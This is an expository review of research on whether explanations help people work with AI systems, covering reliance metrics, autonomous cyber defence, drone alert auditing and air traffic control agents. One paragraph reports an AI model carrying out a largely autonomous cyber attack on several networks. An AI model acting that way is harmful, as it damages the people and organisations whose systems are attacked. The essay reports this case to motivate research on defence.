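The Minecraft experiments tested whether a team did better with explanations than without them, which is easy to confuse with whether it did better than the person alone or the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on judging beer reviews that allows all three comparisons. The team with explanations was 88% accurate.

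| Comparison | What it tests | Accuracy on beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | Whether the AI helps the person | 88% against 82% |
| Team against AI alone | Whether the person adds anything to the AI | 88% against 84% |
| Team with explanations against team without | Whether the explanations add anything | 88% against 89%, a difference that could be chance |

A team of people and an AI can be more accurate than people alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. In all eight earlier studies they tabulated, explanations improved the team's accuracy, but the AI alone was still more accurate than the team.

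In those studies, as in the fog example, an explanation could raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often. Outperforming a person working alone may still be the right goal for a team where the law or ethics requires a person to decide. The Minecraft experiment did not compare the team with the agent alone, because the agent could not place blocks.

### Explanations for right and wrong advice

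Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments so that participants could not do well simply by agreeing with the AI. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, and paid a bonus for beating it. The 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

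Every kind of team was more accurate on average than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same even when operators get worse at catching the AI's errors. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong about eight, so a gain of one percentage point on the 42 would offset a loss of about five points on the eight.

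Better explanations did not solve the problem. For reviews, one of the researchers highlighted the most convincing phrases by hand, but these highlights were not significantly better than the AI's own. The team also tried an "adaptive" explanation that argued for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy did not rise; doubting the AI helps only if the person can find the right answer without it.

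Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's recommendation made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Whether an explanation persuades people of something false seems to depend partly on how easily they can check it, as with RoboLeader's "Dense Fog".

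Explanations written by language models can have the same drawback. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more, and average accuracy did not improve. Persuasive explanations also made response times longer and more variable, which would be a problem for an operator working against a countdown.

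### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 measurements of how human–AI teams performed, taken from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone and 0.23 below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

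The second figure depends heavily on which partner was stronger. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

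Explanations made no significant difference to team performance in this analysis, whether teams were compared with people alone or with the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to dividing tasks between people and AI. That may go too far, because their average combines experiments with very different tasks, people and AI systems, and they acknowledge that they had too few studies to detect whether explanations work in some settings and not others. If explanations speed up novices and slow down experts, the average effect could easily be close to zero.

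The same researchers have since published an update (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. The update covers only generative AI, such as language models, and draws on 420 papers with 1,955 measurements. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 measurements because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

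This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone. This supports explanations less than it may seem, because Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, did not correct for the number of factors they tested, and warn that experiments with explanations may differ in other ways. A gain over people alone could also come from persuasion. The update reports no similar link between explanations and beating the better partner. Its automated methods add some uncertainty, because the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

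In Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced trivia players competed alongside AI agents. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer. They then saw suggestions from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The teams did better than either the people or the agents alone. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%.

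Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question, which they could check for themselves. But they also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, even though coherent reasoning was a better indication that an agent was right.

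## Cyber defence: trust ratings, reliance and correct decisions

Like those trivia players, people who defend computer networks usually have something to check an AI's explanation against, such as traffic records, but they often lack time. On the eve of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia attacked Ukrainian organisations with software that disables computers by deleting key files. Engineers analysed the software within hours, but the attackers were already inside the networks, and the software was still disabling machines a month later. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) use this case in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* to argue that fast detection is not enough if people still have to choose every response.

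Attackers have since begun to automate too. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an attack in which its model Claude targeted several networks at once with little human direction. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a research agenda from the US Army Cyber Institute, call this the first documented autonomous cyber attack. They expect defenders to face attacks that advance at the speed of a language model. Revell (2023), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, describes a UK government research programme that started from a similar forecast that attacks on military networks would, within 10 to 15 years, become too fast and numerous for people to manage alone.

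### A network defender that learned its policy

Most autonomous defenders are trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated network. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to protect a manufacturing plant with 13 machines. At each turn the agent receives 52 bits, four for each machine, that show any suspicious activity and how much access the intruder has. It can then inspect a machine, stop a malicious process, restore the machine to a clean state or set up a decoy.

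The agent loses 0.1 points per turn for each ordinary machine the intruder controls, and 1 point per turn for each server. It loses 10 points if the intruder disrupts the server that runs the plant, and 1 point whenever it restores a machine. These penalties partly indicate how the agent will tend to act. For example, restoring an ordinary machine is worthwhile only if the intruder would otherwise control it for more than ten turns, ignoring any effect on other machines.

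But the penalties describe the agent's goal, not its policy. An operator who sees the agent restore a server wants to know what it reacted to, and that depends on a neural network with three intermediate layers and more than 90,000 weights. A full table of the network's choices, like the one for the small network in the fog example, would need about 4.5 quadrillion rows, although many of the input combinations would never occur.

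Foley and colleagues built this defender from two specialists, one trained against an intruder that heads straight for the plant's main server and the other against an intruder that explores the network first. After four turns, a controller decides which specialist to use. In one version, the controller is a readable rule that selects the second specialist if the intruder has scanned two different machines by then. The rule gives a native explanation of why a particular specialist is in charge, but not of what that specialist does next. To explain the specialist's actions, the researchers used post-hoc methods to estimate which inputs influenced the agent most.

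### Why opacity is a barrier

Dotterrer and colleagues argue that opacity is especially serious in network defence because a wrong action can disrupt the defender's own systems or open a gap for an attacker. Existing policies also hold operators accountable, so they need to understand an action well enough to decide whether to intervene.

The agenda describes the resulting lack of trust as part of a loop. Operators who cannot see why an agent acts cannot predict or improve it, so they do not trust it, and their organisations delay using it. Without experience of such agents, governments cannot write well-judged rules for them. Attackers face fewer constraints, and their progress pushes defenders to deploy agents before anyone has solved these problems.

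The agenda presents the views of four researchers at a military institute, who developed it in weekly meetings over three months. It contains no experiment of its own. The loop also leaves out the possibility that operators are right to distrust an agent. According to the agenda, an agent trained to defend one network cannot easily be moved to a network of a different size or structure, and popular simulators assume that defenders can see far more than they can in practice. A good explanation would not fix those faults, though it might help an operator notice them.

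Dotterrer and colleagues cite research in which explanations raised trust only when operators saw them as relevant to their own decisions, and in which too much explanation overloaded operators in high-risk work. According to research on AI agents in cybersecurity, explanations should also arrive through the channels the team already uses. If a team coordinates by voice, its members may miss or ignore an explanation that appears only in a separate window.

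### Who needs to know what, and when

The UK programme tried to work out what a security analyst needs. Revell reports that one team divided explanations into what happened, what the agent did about it, and when, where, why and how. The team found that explaining each step as it happens requires a different design from explaining an incident afterwards. In evaluations with users, it also found that they needed displays of the context and the remedial actions.

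Suppose an agent disconnects a payroll server at two in the morning. The analyst on duty needs to know which server was disconnected, who can no longer work and how to reverse the action. An investigator the next day needs the sequence of events and the evidence. A developer needs to know which inputs led to the choice in order to judge whether the agent will do the same again. For a neural-network agent, this is the hardest of these questions to answer.

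Another team tried to answer this question by recording the activations inside a trained defender. The team could identify which units mattered for different actions and work out how the agent represented the state of the network. But the later units discarded information that the agent treated as unimportant, so their activations could not show everything it had observed.

The programme also tested a model that combines a neural network with logical rules. It had a clear display and let users question it about individual cases, but it was poor at identifying malicious insiders. Revell notes that this made it hard to show any benefit from the model's explanations. Explanations can also create a security risk, because an attacker might use them to reconstruct a model's training data. Another team on the programme was testing protections against this.

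All of this research was on prototypes. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. In 2026, Dotterrer and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet validated the main ways of explaining such agents in operational defence, including post-hoc estimates of which inputs mattered and explanations written by language models.

### Two measures of reliance

How often an analyst agrees with the AI does not alone show whether an explanation improves the analyst's decisions, because the analyst may have reached the same conclusion independently. Many experiments therefore ask people for a first judgement, show them the AI's advice, and then let them revise it.

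Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this kind of experiment in 2023. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, call them relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) and relative positive self-reliance (RSR). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the rules for counting each case, which amount to:

> RAIR = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI was right
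>
> RSR = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was at first right and the AI was wrong

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. RAIR measures how well people accept help when they need it, and RSR measures how well they resist being misled.

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 alerts and must decide whether each is an attack or harmless. The AI's verdict is right on 14 and wrong on six.

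| | AI right (14 alerts) | AI wrong (6 alerts) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right at first | 9 alerts: keeps the right answer on all 9 | 4 alerts: keeps the right answer on 1, gives it up on 3 |
| Analyst wrong at first | 5 alerts: switches to the right answer on 4, stays wrong on 1 | 2 alerts: stays wrong on both |

The analyst's RAIR is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 and their RSR is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. They finish with 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 right answers out of 20, or 70%. Other ways of using the same verdicts would give different results:

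| What the analyst does | RAIR | RSR | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes a first judgement | 0 | 1 | 55% | 65% |
| Accepts every verdict | 1 | 0 | 100% | 70% |
| Acts as in the example | 0.80 | 0.25 | 90% | 70% |
| Keeps 3 of the 4 right answers that the AI disputes | 0.80 | 0.75 | 80% | 80% |
| Always picks the right side in a disagreement | 1 | 1 | 80% | 90% |

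The analyst in the example judges 20 alerts but does no better than someone who accepts every AI verdict without reading it. The last two analysts agree with the AI equally often, but one is right on two more alerts, so measuring agreement alone would miss the difference between them.

This analyst's RSR depends on only four alerts, so a single decision changes it by 0.25. The measures also ignore the two alerts that both the analyst and the AI got wrong, although those could be the most dangerous. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten measured reliance this way. Another ten counted every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person had thought at first, so the term can mean different things in different experiments.

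### Auditing drone alerts

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to a security task in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. Drones depend on open radio links, which expose them to false signals and jamming. The researchers trained a detector on network traffic and flight data to recognize such attacks, and asked 57 people to check its verdicts after the event.

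The participants were split equally into three groups. The first saw only the detector's verdict. The second had a dashboard that showed how much each input had pushed the detector towards its verdict, how an input affects verdicts in general, and what would have to change to get a different verdict. It also let them try out changes. The third could ask questions in a chat window, where a language model ran the same explanation tools and summarized the results in prose.

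All participants reviewed the same 20 alerts. The researchers chose them so that the detector was right on 14, and included cases where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Participants therefore could not succeed just by following the detector's confidence.

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat | Accepting every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
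| Agreement with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0 |

On these figures, people without explanations did worse than they would have by accepting every verdict. Those with the dashboard did better than that strategy by less than one alert in 20, and those with the chat by about a fifth of an alert. With 19 people in each group, either margin could be due to chance. The difference in accuracy between the dashboard and the chat is also too small to show that one is better.

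Self-reliance varied much more. According to the table, people who used the chat kept a right answer only about one time in nine when the detector's verdict differed. Their average trust rating was 4.23, against 4.20 for the dashboard, so the ratings did not reflect the difference in self-reliance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent prose made the verdicts easier to accept without checking the data behind them.

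Even at face value, the study provides only limited evidence about neural-network agents. The detector was a tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Having so many trees makes it hard to read, but it is not a neural network, and it issued verdicts without taking any action. Participants needed experience with AI or machine learning but not with flying drones or defending networks. They also worked after the incident, so the experiment did not reproduce the time pressure that makes autonomous defence attractive.

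### Statistics that match another study

The reported test statistics are too large for 57 people with one score each. Nguyen and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and calculates H from the differences between the groups' average ranks. H is roughly the number of scores minus one, multiplied by the share of the variation between the groups. For self-reliance, that share is about 18%, based on the reported averages and spreads, so 57 scores should give an H of about 10, but the reported value is 38.26.

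Counting each person's decisions as separate scores could inflate H in this way, but the figures fit a different study. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested explanations of an AI's advice on loan applications, with 306 people in five groups. The same rough calculation for its self-reliance scores gives an H of about 38, close to the reported 38.26.

All five H values in the drone study are identical to those in the loan study, as are all 15 standard deviations and 13 of the 15 averages. The other two averages, the accuracy of the dashboard and chat groups, are 0.65 and 0.63 in the loan study and 0.74 and 0.71 in the drone study. Nguyen and colleagues do not cite the loan study, and the match is unexplained.

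The number of groups also affects whether a result is statistically significant. Both studies report H = 9.09 for accuracy. Differences that large would arise by chance about 5.9% of the time with five groups and 1.1% with three, so the result is significant by the usual 5% standard only with three groups.

The drone results cannot count as independent evidence until someone explains the match. This matters most for the two accuracy figures above 0.70, because they were the only sign that explanations helped people do better than they would have by accepting every verdict.

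### What explanations did in the loan study

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju asked each participant to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice that was right on seven of the ten. One group received no explanations and another had a dashboard. A third used a scripted chat, and a fourth used a version of that chat that prompted people to compare the explanations with the criteria they had used themselves. The researchers later added a group whose chat ran on the language model GPT-4.

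The acceptance rates below show how often people accepted right and wrong advice. They are calculated from the published averages for accuracy and agreement, which is possible because each application had only two possible answers. The rates are accurate to within about two percentage points.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | RSR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
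| None | 62% | 76% | 70% | 0.57 | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 0.29 | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 90% | 87% | 0.23 | 52 min |
| Scripted chat with the user's own criteria | 64% | 85% | 85% | 0.26 | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 87% | 93% | 0.11 | 62 min |

No group reached the 70% accuracy that accepting all the advice would have given, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Explanations made people accept more advice, both right and wrong. People with the dashboard accepted right and wrong advice at almost the same rate, so the explanations had apparently not helped them tell the two apart. The only reason accuracy didn't fall is that the AI was right more often than wrong.

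An explanation that doesn't change accuracy could still do harm if it leads people to make more of the serious errors. Accuracy counts every error equally, but wrongly dismissing an attack could mean losing a drone, while wrongly confirming one might mean only an abandoned mission.

People with the GPT-4 chat also spent almost three times as long on the study as people without explanations, partly because the researchers required them to view at least two explanations for each application. A bank might accept that delay, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to respond at machine speed.

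The GPT-4 group was also worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which facts about an applicant had most influenced the AI, but people in every group rated the explanations about equally clear and complete. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju suggest that the explanations created an illusion of understanding and that fluent conversation strengthened it. The experiment did not test this directly, and its participants were online workers with no stake in the loans. The AI they used was an ensemble, like the drone detector, and not a neural network.

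### Asking people about trust and counting what they do

As with RoboLeader, trust ratings in the loan study did not correctly rank the groups by overreliance. The GPT-4 group gave up its own correct answers most often, yet it tended to report less trust than the other groups with explanations, though that difference could be due to chance.

Ratings partly reflect behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. The correlation does not measure whether the advice was right. People who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less.

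Experiments on other tasks have also found that explanations can make people more inclined to accept advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people given explanations with examples were better at accepting correct advice than people given lists of important features, but worse at keeping their own correct answers than people given no explanation. The sizes of both effects were very uncertain, with plausible values from about 1 percentage point to 25 or more.

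Explanations did somewhat better in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where they raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, so decisions may have improved simply because people accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right.

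None of these experiments tested trained defenders during an attack, but they weaken the assumption that explaining an agent will improve network defence by raising operators' trust. Explanations that encourage acceptance may help an organisation that has struggled to get its staff to use a good agent. If the agent often fails on unfamiliar networks, staff need explanations that help them reject its bad advice, and there is much less evidence for those.

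Second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people stop and think before they accept advice, look more promising. Raees and Papangelis's review lists both among the methods that improved reliance. Nguyen and colleagues propose a version of cognitive forcing for drone defence, in which operators would have to match the AI's claim to a specific pattern in the data before confirming a countermeasure. Such a check would probably suit an audit better than a live attack, in which each pause gives the attacker more time.

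When a response cannot wait, people have to exercise most of their judgement before or after the action. Lohn and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how capable and trustworthy an agent must be for each level of risk. An organisation might, for example, let an agent disconnect a laptop by itself but require approval before it shuts down a main server. They also recommend that agents record their decisions and reasons so that people can review them later, even if there are too many to follow at the time.

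For a neural-network defender, those recorded reasons would have to come from a post-hoc method, and a reviewer would need evidence that they were faithful. Nguyen and colleagues describe a faithfulness test for their detector, which replaces the inputs that the explanation ranks highest with other realistic values and measures how far the detector's confidence in its verdict falls. A large fall suggests that those inputs affected the verdict. But the test covers only the ranking, and a language model that turned the ranking into prose could still add a reason that the detector never used.

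## Air traffic control: what controllers look for before they trust an agent

Unlike the people who judged loan applications, air traffic controllers have a stake in the result and train for months before they handle real traffic. They must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Their software predicts flight paths and warns of possible conflicts, but according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), it does not suggest how to resolve them. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing agents that could do so.

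Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to watch two of these agents in a simulator and comment on what they saw. The findings are preliminary. The paper quotes controllers but does not count their answers or give the number who took part, so it can show how experienced people look for faults in an agent but not how often they find them.

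### Hawk and Falcon

Neither agent is a neural network. Hawk follows written rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, instructors' comments and training materials. Its main rules keep aircraft apart, and others shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. Hawk chooses one clearance (an instruction to change heading or height) at a time.

Falcon uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for a plan. It represents each aircraft's route as a series of points with heights, tries many variations, scores them for safety and efficiency, and generates new ones near the best. When an aircraft enters the sector, the block of airspace that one controller manages, Falcon first looks for the aircraft's most efficient route. It then finds the aircraft that would get in the way, and the aircraft that would get in the way of those, and plans all their routes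 together.

After discussions with controllers, the researchers chose to display the agent's plan and the "relevant aircraft", meaning those that limit what the agent can safely and efficiently do with a selected aircraft. Falcon's screen drew the plan as magenta lines and marked the relevant aircraft with coloured circles. Hawk has no plan beyond its next clearance, so controllers had to judge from a list of its recent clearances whether it was behaving as if it had one. In the Army's three-level model, the plans would count as level 1 and the relevant aircraft as level 2.

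Procter and colleagues call the first display a test of "explainability" and the second a test of "interpretability", but they define both words in their own way. They call an agent explainable if it correctly identifies the relevant aircraft, and interpretable if its clearances make sense given those aircraft. The researchers based both displays on what controllers look at in their own work, which made it easy for controllers to compare the agent's choices with theirs. Neither display shows Hawk's rules or Falcon's scores.

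The controllers thought aloud as they watched. This method can capture when someone notices a fault and the reason they give for it, which a questionnaire afterwards might miss. But people invited to comment probably look harder for faults than they would on a busy shift, and these controllers did not have to accept or reject anything.

### A slow catch-up and an unexplained heading

In one exercise, a faster aircraft was following a slower one the controllers called TomJet. Hawk marked TomJet as relevant because the faster aircraft might catch up with it. The controllers looked at the closing speed, which was 12 knots, or "basically nothing", and concluded that TomJet "was never really relevant traffic".

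At a closing speed of 12 knots, the gap between two aircraft shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes. If the aircraft had been 20 miles apart, the follower would have needed 75 minutes to come within 5 miles of TomJet. At 450 knots, it would have flown more than 560 miles in that time and almost certainly left the sector. If they had been 6 miles apart, it would have needed only five minutes. Closing speed alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the follower would get too close, but the controllers could also see the distances.

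The marking helped them trace the fault, which might otherwise have looked like just an odd instruction, to Hawk's excessive caution about slow catch-ups. They could therefore expect the same fault whenever one aircraft gradually gained on another, but they had no reason to trust Hawk less when two aircraft were crossing. Lee and See call trust that follows such differences "specificity".

The second fault concerned an aircraft with the call sign AKK8. Controllers sometimes steer an aircraft around other traffic by giving it headings that take it off its planned route, which they call vectoring. Once the way is clear, a competent controller lets the crew resume their own navigation. Hawk kept AKK8 on its headings. The controllers could see which aircraft Hawk considered relevant and which clearances it had issued, but neither explained the headings. One said, "We don't understand why it's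 still being vectored," and described it as "over controlling".

This time the display showed a fault but not its cause. Hawk's developers could presumably find the cause in its rules, either a rule that kept AKK8 on its heading or a missing rule that would have released it. With that native explanation, controllers would know when to expect the fault again, but they did not need it to see that a good controller would have acted differently.

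In both cases, the controllers had reason to trust Hawk less, although their own judgement was the study's only standard of correctness. Simple arithmetic supports them on TomJet, but with AKK8, Hawk's rules may have accounted for something the controllers missed.

Trust can also fall too far. One controller described feeling an "increasing amount of negativity towards it" each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, where "it" meant the agent as a whole and not just that fault. A controller who feels this way may start to reject the agent's good clearances too.

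The paper does not mention that either of Hawk's faults brought aircraft too close together, so a count of safe separations would probably have missed both. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not earn controllers' trust, because controllers also expect it to work to their professional standards. The controllers often judged that Hawk and Falcon did not meet those standards.

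### Why fuller plans were harder to read

Falcon showed the controllers more than Hawk did. They saw the benefit of having a complete plan for each aircraft, but found Falcon's behaviour harder to interpret. One controller said that Hawk immediately showed which aircraft were relevant, whereas Falcon also showed its plans for them along with all the other flights, and "it is a lot to interpret".

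Part of the difficulty comes from planning routes together. Suppose aircraft A turns to make room for B, which is avoiding C. A and C never come near each other, but A would have flown straight if C had not been there. A controller can work this out for three aircraft. With eight, there are 28 pairs, and each pair may matter at several points along their routes.

The search also makes the left turn hard to explain. Falcon chose it because the whole plan scored better than the others it tried, not because a rule required it. The magenta lines show only the chosen plan. To explain the turn, a display could have Falcon plan a right turn and show the difference, for example that B would have to fly 12 miles further.

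*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes showing controllers different displays at different times. Its agent, Mallard, has a detailed display in which controllers can inspect every planned route and replay the agent's decisions step by step. This display is for training and checking the agent, since so much detail would burden controllers unnecessarily in routine operations. The Minecraft experiments led to similar advice.

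### Examining an agent like a trainee

Project Bluebird also puts its agents through a version of the course that human controllers take. New trainees at NATS spend five months on a Basic course, which includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues recreated the exercises in a computer model of UK air traffic. Agents can practise on them as often as their developers like, but the final test exercises stay hidden, as they do for trainees.

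In the test, an instructor watches the agent control three half-hour exercises and writes a report on each. The instructor grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then reads all three reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in every area. There is no fixed pass mark. A few isolated errors are unlikely to fail an agent, but a repeated flaw in technique may. The test leaves out radio communication and "human factors", such as how a trainee recovers from mistakes.

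Instructors expect controllers to do more than maintain the minimum separation. The course teaches them to arrange traffic so that, as far as possible, it will stay safe even if they issue no further instructions. For example, if one aircraft has to climb towards another's path, a controller could clear it to climb all the way and plan to turn it later, or stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. Both might work, but the first relies on a later instruction that a busy controller could forget. An agent that relied on later instructions in this way might always keep aircraft far enough apart and still receive a poor grade.

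Such grades are useful only if instructors agree on them. Carvell and colleagues mixed recordings of human trainees with recordings of the agents and had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 scenarios. Including the trainees let them check whether instructors had particular trouble grading the agents.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns the same computer model, adds that the agents should be able to explain their plans accurately, because planning is one of the skills in the course. The model can turn an agent's plan into flight strips, the slips trainees use to record instructions and look for conflicts, so an instructor can check the plan in a familiar form.

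### How controllers trust colleagues and tools

Procter (2025) argues in *Trustworthy AI* that research on trustworthy AI usually overlooks how people already deal with problems of trust in their work tools. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) studied this in *Trust & Air Traffic Control* by observing two UK operations rooms and interviewing controllers.

Controllers initially trust a new colleague because they trust the training and tests the colleague has passed, and they adjust that trust as they work together. With an experienced colleague whose style they know, they leave more unsaid and use shortcuts that get aircraft through a sector faster and with less fuel. With a newly qualified colleague, they are more formal and state their intentions explicitly.

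Controllers treat tools more warily, and they are trained never to rely on a tool alone. They learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual cases call for a check, and they compare one tool with another. They also use what they know about how a tool works. For example, the tool that detects conflicts in upper airspace bases its predictions on the clearances controllers have issued. A controller who understands this knows that a prediction may be wrong if a crew does not follow a clearance.

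### Dogs, colleagues and opaque machines

If controllers can trust a colleague without seeing into their mind, perhaps they do not need to see into an agent either. Wood (2026) makes this argument in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, mainly about military AI. He follows the psychologists Malle and Ullman in dividing trust into judgements about whether someone is capable, reliable, sincere and ethical. If an opaque system works as intended in a wide range of tests, people can judge it capable and reliable. If it also holds back whenever a target is unclear, they might reasonably call it ethical. Wood concludes that trust does not require transparency, because people trust one another in all four ways without knowing how others reach their decisions.

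Wood's model for working with AI is the military dog. A dog's handler cannot read its mind and knows that it may disobey, but has trained with it and can sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood wants the operators of opaque AI to become "handlers" who take part in the system's training, see its mistakes, and try to trick it into making more. They would help decide on repairs when it fails and take responsibility for what it does.

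Wood thinks explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well, but could also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's instincts. He suggests that a system whose explanations turn out to be wrong may lose more trust than one that never offered any.

The Bluebird findings support part of Wood's argument. Controllers trust people based on their training and experience, and showing controllers more of an agent did not guarantee that they trusted it. But an operator's trust needs to be calibrated, and Wood's examples mostly show that people can trust without transparency, not that they can do so accurately. He observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes in a footnote that owners are not always as good at predicting what the animals will do. A controller who trusted an agent more but was less able to predict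 it would be dangerous.

Human controllers are also trusted only within limits. They must qualify separately for each sector they work in, however good their record in other sectors. In the UK, they must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. Colleagues can ask a controller about a plan that looks odd.

A test designed for people may reveal less about a machine. Instructors have seen many trainees, so they have a fair idea of how someone who passes will handle traffic that the exercises did not cover. They have no such experience with a newly trained network, which might pass the test for reasons that no longer apply when the traffic changes.

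### When a record is enough

An agent's record can show that it is reliable if conditions stay much the same, failures are common enough to appear in the record, people notice them, and nobody changes the agent. A controller who had watched Hawk handle hundreds of slow catch-ups could predict how it would handle the next one without seeing its rules.

Rare failures are harder to rule out. If an agent fails in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

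| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three half-hour exercises without a failure would therefore be little evidence of how often an agent fails. They are more informative when an instructor grades each decision, because a risky technique can show up many times before it causes an accident. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million half-hour runs would take about three million runs without a failure, or 171 years of continuous control. A simulator can run many exercises at once, but the results apply to real operations only to the extent that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

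An agent's failures may also cluster in situations that were rare or missing when it built up its record, as in the fog example. Wood accepts that handlers cannot be sure how a system will behave in a new environment, and wants their training to make this clear. But they first have to recognise that the environment is new. Traffic that looks ordinary to a controller may contain a combination of speeds and routes that was missing from the agent's training. Knowing what the agent takes into account could help the controller notice this before anything goes wrong.

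Wood points out two more differences between AI and dogs. A dog's mistake often has a cause specific to the moment, such as fear, whereas an AI system's mistake may be a sign of a wider fault, and networked systems can share that fault. If the same agent controlled ten sectors and failed in one, its clean record in the other nine would give little reassurance.

The two Hawk incidents show what a display can add to a record. After seeing and understanding one case, the controllers knew that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups and could predict other cases, without waiting for statistics. Wood's handlers might reach the same conclusion by watching the agent in training, and the two methods would probably work best together.

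### What the European regulator asks for

In a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) warns that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It says that users should have the information they need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, and that the level of explanation should suit the safety risk and the situation.

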